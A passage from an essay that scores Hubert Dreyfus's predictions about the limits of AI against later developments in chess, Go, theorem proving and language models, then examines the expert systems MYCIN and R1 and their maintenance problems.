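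Dreyfus thought chess was more than a larger version of checkers, although its rules are just as exact. When there are too many possibilities to manage, programmers borrow methods from people, such as judging which side has the better position, and Dreyfus thought these methods worked only for someone with human abilities. He recommended that people and machines cooperate. A player who zeroed in on the interesting part of the board and left a machine to count out the possibilities "would be a formidable opponent". For machines working alone, he wrote, current difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near".

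### The first-step fallacy

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a leading anthology of AI research, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Each branch does bring him closer, but he can get no closer than the top of the tree.

Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. Alchemists had early success distilling quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, then spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but by working on the atomic nucleus. He thought AI might also be an achievable goal pursued by a hopeless method, so he suggested research on a quite different kind of machine.

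In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called this mistake the "first step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal. He quoted Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation, who said that the step from being unable to do something to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well. Dreyfus thought this was too generous, because it accepted that the researchers were heading the right way. In his view, researchers could call a success a first step only if they had reason to believe that more steps like it would reach the goal.

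One of Dreyfus's targets was a program by Ross Quillian that stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words for a computer to use in understanding sentences. Minsky, who included it in a 1968 collection, estimated that it contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. He admitted that the programs in the collection would bog down as their files grew, but called them "steps toward ways to handle knowledge".

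The fallacy is real, and Minsky's own figures show why the label was apt. Exposing it removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect failure. Neither a small success nor a delay of a few years shows whether progress will continue. Dreyfus was less careful about the delay, which he took as a sign that progress had ended.

### Assumptions, bodies and background

The 1972 book also tried to explain why researchers stayed so optimistic. Dreyfus attributed this to four assumptions:

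- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete operations, with something like on/off switches. He answered that a nerve impulse may be all-or-nothing, but the brain seems to use the rate of impulses and to combine signals in a graded way, more like an analogue device.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. He answered that planets do not solve differential equations in order to stay in orbit, so a rule that describes behaviour need not be one that anybody follows.
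- The epistemological assumption is that people can express all knowledge in formal terms, and hence that a machine could use rules to reproduce intelligent behaviour even if people don't use them.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

An engineer who only wants a machine to behave intelligently can give up the first two, since the machine doesn't have to work the way people do. The case against AI therefore rests mostly on the other two.

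Dreyfus argued that programs face a circular problem when they interpret objects. A knife means something different at dinner, in an operation and in a fight. A program needs to know which situation it is dealing with before it can interpret the knife, but it has to recognise the situation from objects such as the knife. If it appeals to a broader situation, it must recognise that one too. People don't have this problem, he argued, because they are always in some situation already. They carry over their sense of what is going on from the moment before and update it.

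He traced this ability to the body and to a shared way of life. People use physical skills without analysing them, and their bodily needs make some things matter to them and others not. Their culture shapes those needs as they grow up. They also take for granted a great deal about how people live, and a programmer would have to make all of this background explicit. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could, because he did not think it consisted of facts. Oettinger, who wrote the book's preface, observed that this argument led Dreyfus to see computers as limited more by their lack of a body than by their lack of a mind.

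A team at the Stanford Research Institute had run into a related difficulty while simulating a robot, when 90 percent of its effort went into simulating the robot's surroundings. The team concluded that the most efficient store of information about the real world was the real world itself. Dreyfus found this interesting but objected that the robot would still have to treat what it saw as a set of facts and pick out the ones that mattered.

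He also limited his conclusion to attempts to program a fully formed adult intelligence. He wrote that the psychology and computing of the time could not settle whether a computer might begin like a child and learn from there, although he suspected that learning required the same human abilities.

### Papert's factual charges

Papert (1968) made the most detailed reply in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He was second in command of MIT's robot project, and he was furious, as were others. By Dreyfus's account, people at a meeting RAND had held to discuss the 1965 paper called it "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". When one participant defended the suggestion that people and computers should work together, Papert protested against giving Dreyfus credit for anything.

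The most famous charge concerns Dreyfus's 1965 statement that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, which beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary of what computers could do had failed. If it was not, he argued, the boundary lay beyond the ability of many human players, and researchers who aimed at ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. In 1972 Dreyfus called himself "a rank amateur" and noted that the program had lost all its tournament games in the past two years. This was a fair point about the program's strength, but he had never said how strong a program would have to be to count against him.

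Papert was also right about checkers. Dreyfus had called it a simple formal game partly because a program could "explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With about seven legal moves at each turn, which is Papert's figure, the number of sequences is

7²⁰ ≈ 80,000,000,000,000,000.

At a million sequences a second, the search would take about 2,500 years. Papert conceded that Dreyfus might have meant only occasional lines of forced moves, but chess has those too. Either way, the stated difference between the two games does not hold. By 1972 Dreyfus had replaced checkers with noughts and crosses as an example of a simple formal game, and he cited Samuel's checkers program as a partial success in the complex formal area. These changes made the table more accurate, but they placed a strong program in an area where he had expected little.

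The evidence for stagnation was thin too. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from the 1963 anthology, and Papert suspected that some of them played badly because they were full of bugs. Dreyfus had also never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert said the obstacle for the print reader was the cost of competing with human typists, and that by 1968 customers could choose from several dozen kinds. He also argued more generally that a maturing field turns to technical problems that outsiders mistake for a lack of progress, and he compared AI to aviation, where many researchers could not build an aeroplane. This argument is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any slow period.

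Papert made two corrections that concern people's reputations. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding his chess program's failures and of publishing a 1962 article that made success seem close. Papert pointed out that the article described people following a set of rules, not a computer playing chess, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon published their "mediocre" verdict four months later. He also explained that the supposedly new geometry proof came from a trial by hand of rules Minsky proposed at Dartmouth in 1956, before anyone had written Gelernter's program, which went on to prove harder theorems. Dreyfus repeated both stories in 1972. Papert's corrections do a lot to clear Simon and Gelernter, but they have little bearing on whether symbolic programs would stall.

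### Papert's logical charges

Papert's main philosophical complaint was that Dreyfus kept moving from "I cannot imagine the algorithm" to "there is none". He called this the "unthinkable fallacy". Against the circle in meaning he offered two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Each unknown depends on the other, but the equations can still be solved. Adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A definition can also refer to itself without looping forever. A programmer can define the factorial of n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and set the factorial of 0 to 1. The calculation then stops at 0, so the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1, or 6. Papert thought that a chess program could define "danger" in a similar way.

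This refutes the circle as Dreyfus stated it, because a program can solve some problems whose parts depend on one another. It does not show how to write a program that understands conversation. The equations can be solved by a known method, and the factorial stops because the numbers get smaller. Nobody had found anything comparable for ordinary language, and Papert agreed that ambiguity in speech, vision and text was a serious practical problem. His better example was a vision program by a researcher named Guzman, which divided a line drawing into separate solid objects. Each junction of lines was ambiguous on its own, but the program combined the junctions into an interpretation of the whole scene. Dreyfus had said that a computer could not see the outline of a cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert replied that a trivial use of Guzman's program would do this.

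Dreyfus also inferred that digital computers cannot tolerate ambiguity because they work with exact, discrete data. Papert called this a pun. The symbol x is definite as a symbol, but it can stand for a number that the program has not yet worked out. Exact machinery can therefore represent something inexact, which removes Dreyfus's main support for generalizing from the programs of his day to every possible program for a digital computer.

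The horse-race argument fails as a comparison with people, because bettors also leave out relevant facts and lose money. Papert used the term "superhuman human fallacy" for faulting a machine because it falls short of a standard that no person meets. But the argument still raises a narrower question of how people can ignore nearly everything they know and still quite often notice the odd fact that matters. Papert answered that a computer need not search a whole list, any more than a person reads the entire telephone directory to find one number. Alphabetical order helps only someone who already has a name to look up, though, and the bettor does not know to look up goldenrod. Papert noted that almost nothing was known about how quickly a computer could find the entries in a large list that most resemble a given one, which is closer to what the bettor needs.

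Papert responded to the regress by arguing that people can tell the essential from the accidental only when they know enough about the subject, and that the programs Dreyfus had studied contained almost no knowledge. They might have played bad chess for that reason and not because they were computers. To see even a simple scene, a machine would need knowledge of shadows, perspective, the stability of objects and much else, "not to infinity" but perhaps more than one programmer could supply with one IBM 7094. Papert therefore expected the main barriers to be money and a shortage of skilled people. Dreyfus thought no budget would be large enough, because he did not believe that human knowledge is a store of facts. The programs of 1968 could not settle the disagreement, because none contained enough knowledge to test it.

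## Which of Dreyfus's claims were right, and which were wrong?

The programs of 1968 contained too little knowledge to settle the argument between Dreyfus and Papert, but later programs settled much of it. Dreyfus divided mental tasks into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each, so his claims are easier to check than those of most critics.

| Forecast in 1965 | Tests | Result |
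|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which meaning and context don't matter: programmable | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Right, and mostly done by 1965 |
| Simple formal tasks: programmable, with more progress to come | Checkers; reading a typed page | Right. Print readers were on sale by 1968, and Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved checkers in 2007 |
| Complex formal tasks: programmable only to a small extent | Chess; Go; difficult proofs | Wrong about chess by 1997, Go by 2016 and proofs by 2026 |
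| Non-formal tasks: "totally intractable" | Translation; distorted patterns; riddles | Wrong, by stages, from about 2012 to the mid-2020s |

Dreyfus correctly predicted that computers would succeed in two areas, but he was wrong that they would get stuck in two others. The first two forecasts were fairly safe, since programs could already do many of those tasks. The other two had no deadline, and such forecasts can only look worse with time. If he had said that computers would not succeed in those two areas before 1985, he would have been almost entirely right. None of Simon's four predictions came true within the ten years he gave them, so Dreyfus's forecasts were more accurate over that period.

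### Chess

Dreyfus was right about the chess programs of 1965. But in 1967, Greenblatt's program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus and won a tournament game against another human player, which counts against his view that AI was near its limits.

Dreyfus's reasons for expecting little from chess programs are a better test. He thought their definitions of ideas such as "danger" would be crude or circular. He also argued that any rule for narrowing the search would sometimes discard the winning move, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He admitted that in chess the second objection was only practical, because a machine could in principle calculate everything.

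Deep Blue used fixed rules to score positions, and in May 1997 it beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With about 35 legal moves in each position, that is enough to look six half-moves ahead. If alpha-beta pruning works perfectly, each further half-move multiplies the work by only about 5.9, the square root of 35, and the same 36 billion positions are enough to look 13 half-moves ahead. That depth made up for a lot of missing judgment, because a program that cannot define danger very well can still search 13 half-moves ahead and check whether it loses a piece.

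Deep Blue's victory counts against Dreyfus on his own terms. The machine had none of the three abilities on his list, and it won mostly by what he called counting out. Grandmasters helped to build it, but that doesn't defend him, because he had already said that methods borrowed from people were no use without human abilities, and that relying on them in a formal game was "doomed to failure".

In a footnote, Dreyfus observed that wherever anyone had compared a program that used heuristics with one that didn't, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition or chess, the program without heuristics had done at least as well. This was a good point against Newell and Simon, who thought heuristics were the key to intelligence. It also suggested that plain calculation might go further than anyone expected, which Dreyfus did not consider.

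His advice that people and machines should cooperate turned out better. In 1998 Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and for some years a strong player with a computer could beat either one alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

### Go

Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go, which has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four half-moves ahead means considering 250⁴, or 3.9 billion, lines, compared with 1.5 million in chess. It is also much harder to write down what makes a position good in Go than in chess.

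Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. One neural network suggested a few promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search program explored the sequences of moves that could follow. The networks had learned from games between people and games AlphaGo played against itself.

In a 1965 table, Dreyfus listed "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the procedure needed for chess and Go. That is a fair description of AlphaGo, if a network's quick judgment of a whole board counts as intuition. So for Go, he was roughly right about the procedure but wrong that a digital computer could not carry it out. For chess, he was wrong about both the procedure needed and what a digital computer could do.

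### Difficult proofs

Dreyfus expected computers to do well in branches of mathematics where a mechanical procedure can settle every question. In other branches, he thought proofs took intuition as well as calculation. The first famous computer-assisted proof, of the four-colour theorem in 1976, fitted his advice about cooperation between people and computers, since two mathematicians reduced the problem to a long list of cases and a computer checked them. But in 1996 a symbolic program at Argonne National Laboratory found a proof by itself for an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s.

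The results of 2026 are on a much larger scale. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that primes become sparser among larger numbers, but irregularly, and that Riemann connected this pattern to what is now called the zeta function. His hypothesis limits how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error at that point is at most about 550, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number.

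On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The announcement overshadowed another that day, in which Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University gave a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing fluids. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

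The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

- The statement of the hypothesis was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors for dozens of people.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
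- Several independent programs checked the proof and accepted it.

The last check matters because a proof checker can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on this proof, and it comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

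Checking a proof in Lean is a simple formal task in Dreyfus's sense, and he would have expected a computer to do it. Finding the proof is harder. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, first in a simpler setting and then in one where two ideas looked likely to combine. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge regards as crucial. In 1965 Dreyfus had imagined a person structuring the problem and a machine working out the details. Alpöge did some of the structuring, but Claude's contribution went beyond working out details.

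Dreyfus's forecast that computers could not prove such theorems was wrong, even if the proof turns out to be an immense calculation with little insight in it. A defender of Dreyfus could suspect that it is, because nobody has yet explained the proof in a form people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians will be better able to judge how much insight the proof contains once they understand it.

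### Translation, distorted patterns and riddles

Dreyfus was most definite about the non-formal area, which includes most of what people do all day. He discussed a proposal by Paul Armer of RAND to look for clearly defined tasks that only people could do but that machines might eventually manage. Dreyfus thought the non-formal tasks fit this description, but said that machines able to do them "could not be digital computers".

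Translation is the clearest test. In 1963 Oettinger's unsolved problem was how to use a word's context to choose the right equivalent. By 2026 language models do this correctly most of the time, and people rely on them to translate news, letters and manuals between widely spoken languages, so the problem is far from "totally intractable". It is not fully solved, because the models are weaker in languages with little text online, and publishers and lawyers still want a human translator to check the result.

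Websites accidentally tested Dreyfus's claim about distorted patterns for years. From about 2000, many asked visitors to read a few warped letters, because people could do it and programs could not. Dreyfus would have expected this to work, and for a while it did. But in 2014 Google reported that its own software could read the hardest of these puzzles with 99.8 percent accuracy. Neural networks also learned to recognise faces, animals and handwriting from almost any angle.

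Riddles, which Dreyfus listed, are a less important test. Language models can solve new riddles as well as famous ones. A few years ago, models often gave the stock answer to a famous riddle even when a changed detail made that answer wrong, which suggests that they were partly relying on memory.

Dreyfus had argued that a program faces a circularity problem with language, because it must settle the meaning of every word before it can settle the meaning of any. A transformer starts with a provisional set of numbers for each word and adjusts it based on the other words, repeating this layer by layer, often dozens of times, so no word has to be settled first. Papert was right that a computer can deal with parts that depend on one another. But Dreyfus had also said that people make meanings only as definite as the task requires, and what a transformer does is closer to this than a dictionary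 and a list of grammatical rules would be.

### Two meanings of "digital computer"

Whether Dreyfus deserves credit for this depends on what he meant by a digital computer. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus used the term loosely, usually to mean a computer programmed in the symbolic style. This reading fits Dreyfus's arguments, which are nearly all about explicit facts and exact rules, but not his forecast. In the summary at the front of the 1965 paper, he says that significant progress in the two hard areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype is the human brain. At the end of the paper, he looks forward to "non-digital automata".

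Dreyfus's claim was wrong about hardware. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Claude all run on digital chips that perform exact operations on discrete numbers. If a task needs graded or fuzzy quantities, the program represents them with numbers, much as Papert had said it could.

Dreyfus's claim largely held for hand-written rules. Nobody has written rules that translate well or recognise a face in bad light, and the programs that do these things learned to do them from examples. There are exceptions in the complex formal area, where people wrote most of Deep Blue and all of the Argonne theorem prover by hand. Somebody might also have written better rules, given another fifty years and much faster machines.

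Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in support of his view. At a discussion in 1961, Shannon said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Muehlhauser quotes more of the remark than Dreyfus did, including Shannon's point that nobody would be able to say what a particular transistor in such a machine was for, only what a group of components did together.

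This is a good description of a neural network, except that the new type of computer turned out to be a new type of program running on the old type of computer. Each transistor in the chip still has a simple job, but the learned connection strengths do not.

Dreyfus cited Shannon as the one person who saw that a digital computer, by its nature, cannot cope with ambiguity. But Shannon had not gone that far. In the same remarks, he said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, though it might be very slow and someone would first have to describe the brain in full detail. In 1963 he wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had "a long-range future", but that he did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Simulated networks then had at most a few thousand cells. Shannon saw much the same weakness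 in existing programs as Dreyfus did, but his forecasts have held up better because he did not treat it as a limit on all digital computers.

### What Dreyfus made of neural networks

In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a professor of engineering at Berkeley, argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that symbolic AI was failing because it assumed that every area of life has a theory, meaning a set of basic elements and rules that a programmer can write down. A child who plays with water and sand for several years may learn how they typically behave without having any theory of liquids and solids. Neural networks do not need such a theory either. The brothers discussed a small network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched ideas such as generation or nationality, but most matched nothing that anybody could name, as Shannon had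 expected of his new machine.

Researchers simulated these networks on digital computers, and the brothers did not object, so Dreyfus had in effect dropped the claim about hardware. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) described all his work since 1965 as an attempt to justify his intuition that good old-fashioned AI would fail, which is a more modest aim than he had announced in his 1965 paper. He also conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, though he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

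Dreyfus was not much more hopeful about neural networks than about symbolic AI. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart wrote that neural networks "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". In 1992 he said that this now looked likely.

Dreyfus's main worry about neural networks was generalisation. A network learns from examples and must then treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but the examples do not determine what counts as the same type. He illustrated this with a story about an army project to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The network did very well on pictures held back from training but failed completely on a new set taken later. The researchers had taken all the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source and the story may be a legend, but networks do make this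 kind of mistake. In 2018 researchers found that a network trained to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays was partly recognising which hospital had taken them.

A designer can prevent such mistakes by building a network that can learn only sensible generalisations. Dreyfus replied that the intelligence would then be the designer's, and the network would fail in any situation the designer had not foreseen. He also objected that when a network is trained on labelled examples, the person who chooses the examples and the right answers does much of the thinking.

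He was kinder to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the reward or penalty that follows. He called it "a small step in the right direction". One such program had become as good as a strong tournament player at backgammon by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. But he did not see how the approach could learn which features of a situation matter. A feature may be important only in combination with others, and just 30 features have 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. No computer could keep statistics on all the combinations in an ordinary day. He thought the brain might manage it because it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections. He concluded that substantial progress was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

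"The foreseeable future" is too vague to score. AlexNet came twenty years later, and few people in 1992 could foresee that far. Dreyfus's reasons are easier to judge, and they have not held up well. His description of the brain implies at least 100,000 billion connections. GPT-3 could write fluent prose in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, less than one five-hundredth of that number. Solving the problem of combinations also did not require a separate record for each one. A transformer works out anew for each text which words bear on which others, using the same connection strengths every time.

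### Generalisation, bodies and common sense

Part of Dreyfus's remaining case is now settled. In 1992 he suggested that a neural network might need the same size, architecture and initial connections as a brain to generalise as people do. Networks can now generalise to new sentences, pictures and mathematical problems in ways that people find sensible without copying the brain's wiring, so that close a match is unnecessary, at least for these purposes.

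Networks probably do not generalise in the same way as people. The X-ray network made a mistake that no radiologist would make, and language models need far more text than any child hears. Dreyfus was right to expect these differences, but wrong to think that they would prevent the method from working.

The brothers made the stronger claim that a network can learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shares human needs and emotions and has a humanlike body that can get hurt. Language models have no such body, yet they can explain what a knife is for at dinner, in an operation and in a fight. Dreyfus could have answered that they learned this from people with bodies, who wrote the training text and rated the models' answers. This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim from saying that a machine needs a body to saying that it needs to learn from somebody who has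 one. The original claim may still be true of physical skills such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which text alone does not teach.

Dreyfus's claims about common sense are the hardest to judge because the term can mean different things. Language models have a great deal of common sense, with some odd gaps, if it means giving sensible answers to everyday questions. But it can also mean caring about what happens or having a sense of what it is like to be a person, and there is no agreed test for either. In 1965 Dreyfus asked only whether computers could behave intelligently in the way that children and some animals do, and by that standard he was mostly wrong about language. His later writing relies more on needs, moods and culture, so more of it can't be tested.

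### Other people's verdicts

Muehlhauser expected to dislike the 1965 paper, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He suspected it would have persuaded him at the time, though he couldn't be sure because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone. He counts Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed famous AI predictions in 2014, among the writers who thought Dreyfus was right on many points, even if he sometimes overstated his case or was needlessly rude. These verdicts are fair as judgments of Dreyfus's criticism of particular methods. Muehlhauser was also writing in 2016, just after AlphaGo's victory and before large language models existed.

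In *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), Schuering and Schmid concluded that newer systems had not completely refuted Dreyfus. They took his claim to be that AI would never have common sense, moral reasoning, awareness of context or emotions. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that hits a pole to avoid killing a person seems to make an ethical choice, but they argue that it only follows what its programmers put in. In their view, current systems come close to showing everything Dreyfus said they would lack, but "in an almost imposter-type way".

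Schuering and Schmid protect Dreyfus from refutation by crediting him with a claim about real understanding, whereas his 1965 paper was about translating, recognising patterns and playing games. If a convincing performance does not count against that claim, it is hard to see what would. They themselves remark that Dreyfus's statements are very open-ended. They have a better case on the narrower question of whether machines can reason about ethics reliably enough to trust, but Dreyfus made no forecast about that in 1965.

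Dreyfus was right about the weaknesses of one method but wrong about what computers in general could do. He saw that people use a great deal of knowledge that they never put into words, and that programs built from explicit facts and rules would have trouble without it. But his conclusion that digital computers would never translate a novel or play good chess also assumed that there was no other way to program them, and that no amount of calculation could make up for the missing knowledge. He could not have established either assumption from the programs he studied.

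## Was the expert systems boom another case of false confidence?

The general problem solvers of the 1950s and 1960s contained almost no knowledge of any subject. Papert thought programmers could supply that knowledge, and Dreyfus thought they could not. Expert systems were an attempt to supply it one speciality at a time. They worked well enough to start an industry in the early 1980s, but the industry shrank badly after 1987. That makes them a failed route to human-level AI only if somebody had offered them as one.

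### Rules and an engine to run them

An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose the knowledge base contains two rules about a car:

1. If the headlights are dim, the battery is low.
2. If the battery is low, charge it.

The engine can work forwards from facts. If a driver reports dim headlights, rule 1 establishes that the battery is low, and rule 2 then gives the advice to charge it. The engine can also work backwards from a question. To determine whether to recommend charging, it searches for a rule that ends in that advice and finds rule 2, which requires a low battery. Rule 1 can establish this if the headlights are dim. No rule determines whether the headlights are dim, so the program prompts the driver for this.

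*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, mostly worked backwards from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. Its developers kept the medical rules separate from the inference engine that applied them, so they could add a rule without rewriting the program. MYCIN could justify its advice by showing the rules it had used. The paper also points out that if-then rules are very old. By about 650 BC, Babylonian scribes had filled thousands of tablets with them, some of them medical. One omen warned that if a horse enters a man's house and bites an ass or a man, the owner of the house will die. An inference engine would apply that rule in the same way as a sound one, so its advice can only be as good as its rules.

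### MYCIN and the specialists

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program unusually carefully. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from a county hospital's records. Seven Stanford doctors and a medical student prescribed drugs for each case after reading a summary, and MYCIN prescribed from the same summaries. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

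| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most graders accepted the prescription, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Best-rated Stanford faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Treatment the patient received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, on ten cases, so the safe conclusion is that it was about as good as the specialists. The eight graders also disagreed with one another. When MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone in one case, four would have done the same and four called it unacceptable. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection, but so did those of three faculty specialists and of the doctors who had treated the patients, though those doctors often prescribed more drugs than necessary.

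This was still a real achievement, within narrow limits. Somebody had already examined each patient and decided what to put in the summary. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

### R1 goes to work

R1, later called XCON, did go into regular use at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the parts for their VAX computers, and many orders lacked an essential component or included parts that would not work together. R1 checked each order, added what was missing, and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go. DEC had failed several times to write an ordinary program for this.

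John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1 and describes its early history in *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981). In a trial in late 1979, six experts found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, all easy to fix, and DEC began using the program in January 1980. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives a lower figure of $25 million and says that R1 had by then processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. Either sum was enough to impress other companies, and by 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use and the chemical company DuPont had 100.

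McDermott acknowledged that he was lucky to have started with DEC's VAX computers. Configuring them was hard enough to be worth automating but still manageable. He had nearly started with the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. If he had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

### Why the rules were hard to write and harder to keep

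R1's first version, finished in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that this was half the knowledge it needed. To get the rest, he gave R1 harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. They could see what was wrong with a configuration, but they had not been able to list everything they knew in advance. For two parts of the job, they swore that they had told him everything, but they were wrong. Each mistake R1 made reminded them of several more rules. By September it had about 750, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

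People at DEC then expected R1 to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly, but from May to December 1980, DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40 percent of them. The reports were split fairly evenly among five types: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the list of components, errors in the orders as typed, and misreadings of correct results. The first two types reflect bad configuration knowledge, which therefore affected perhaps 16 percent of orders. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. This is a mild case of Dreyfus's endless list of relevant facts, and the accuracy figures for 1986 suggest that DEC eventually supplied most of the facts R1 needed.

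But the list kept changing because DEC kept changing its products. Wright (1993) cites the company's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of R1's product knowledge changed every year, and says R1 had as many as 6,000 rules by some counts. If the rules changed at the same rate, someone had to revise about ten of them every working day.

The rules also affected one another. R1 tested all of them at every step, and when several applied, it gave priority to one written for a more specific situation. A new rule for a special case could therefore act before an older general rule and change the configuration so that the older rule no longer applied. There are 31,125 possible pairs among 250 rules and about 18 million among 6,000. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which kept most pairs from interacting, but anyone changing a rule still had to know which others the change might affect.

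McDermott at first reported that adding rules was easy. The drawbacks became clear when his team rewrote R1 in 1980 and cut it from about 750 rules to 500. Some cuts came from a better programming language, but about 150 of the old rules had been redundant, too narrow, or a complicated way of doing something simple. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a knowledge base convoluted. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside DEC, called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over R1. The company later designed a new rule language, largely to make R1's successor easier to change.

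Outside its speciality, an expert system could go wrong without warning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that systems like MYCIN focus on one task and often do not specify the limits of their knowledge. A history by the software company Scry AI mentions that John McCarthy had criticised expert systems in 1984 for lacking common sense. His example was MYCIN, which would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient might die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rule about replacing the lost fluid, which a doctor would know to do.

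R1 had a less dangerous version of the same problem. About a fifth of DEC's orders were incomplete, and R1 always added the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the diagrams useless, because the factory wanted to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott's team fixed this with less than a month's work, but a person first had to notice that the program was solving the wrong problem. Programs that reasoned from first principles might have coped better with the unexpected, but Bobrow and colleagues reported that they were usually too slow for anything except research.

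### What the boom promised

The best-known advocate of expert systems was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose definition of progress Dreyfus had compared to climbing a tree to reach the moon. In the mid-1960s he and Joshua Lederberg started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. Feigenbaum thought that a program's skill comes mainly from what it knows about its subject, and much less from how it reasons. MYCIN and R1 support this view for their own subjects. But the view is only about where expertise comes from, and human-level AI would also have to cope with situations in which nobody is an expert.

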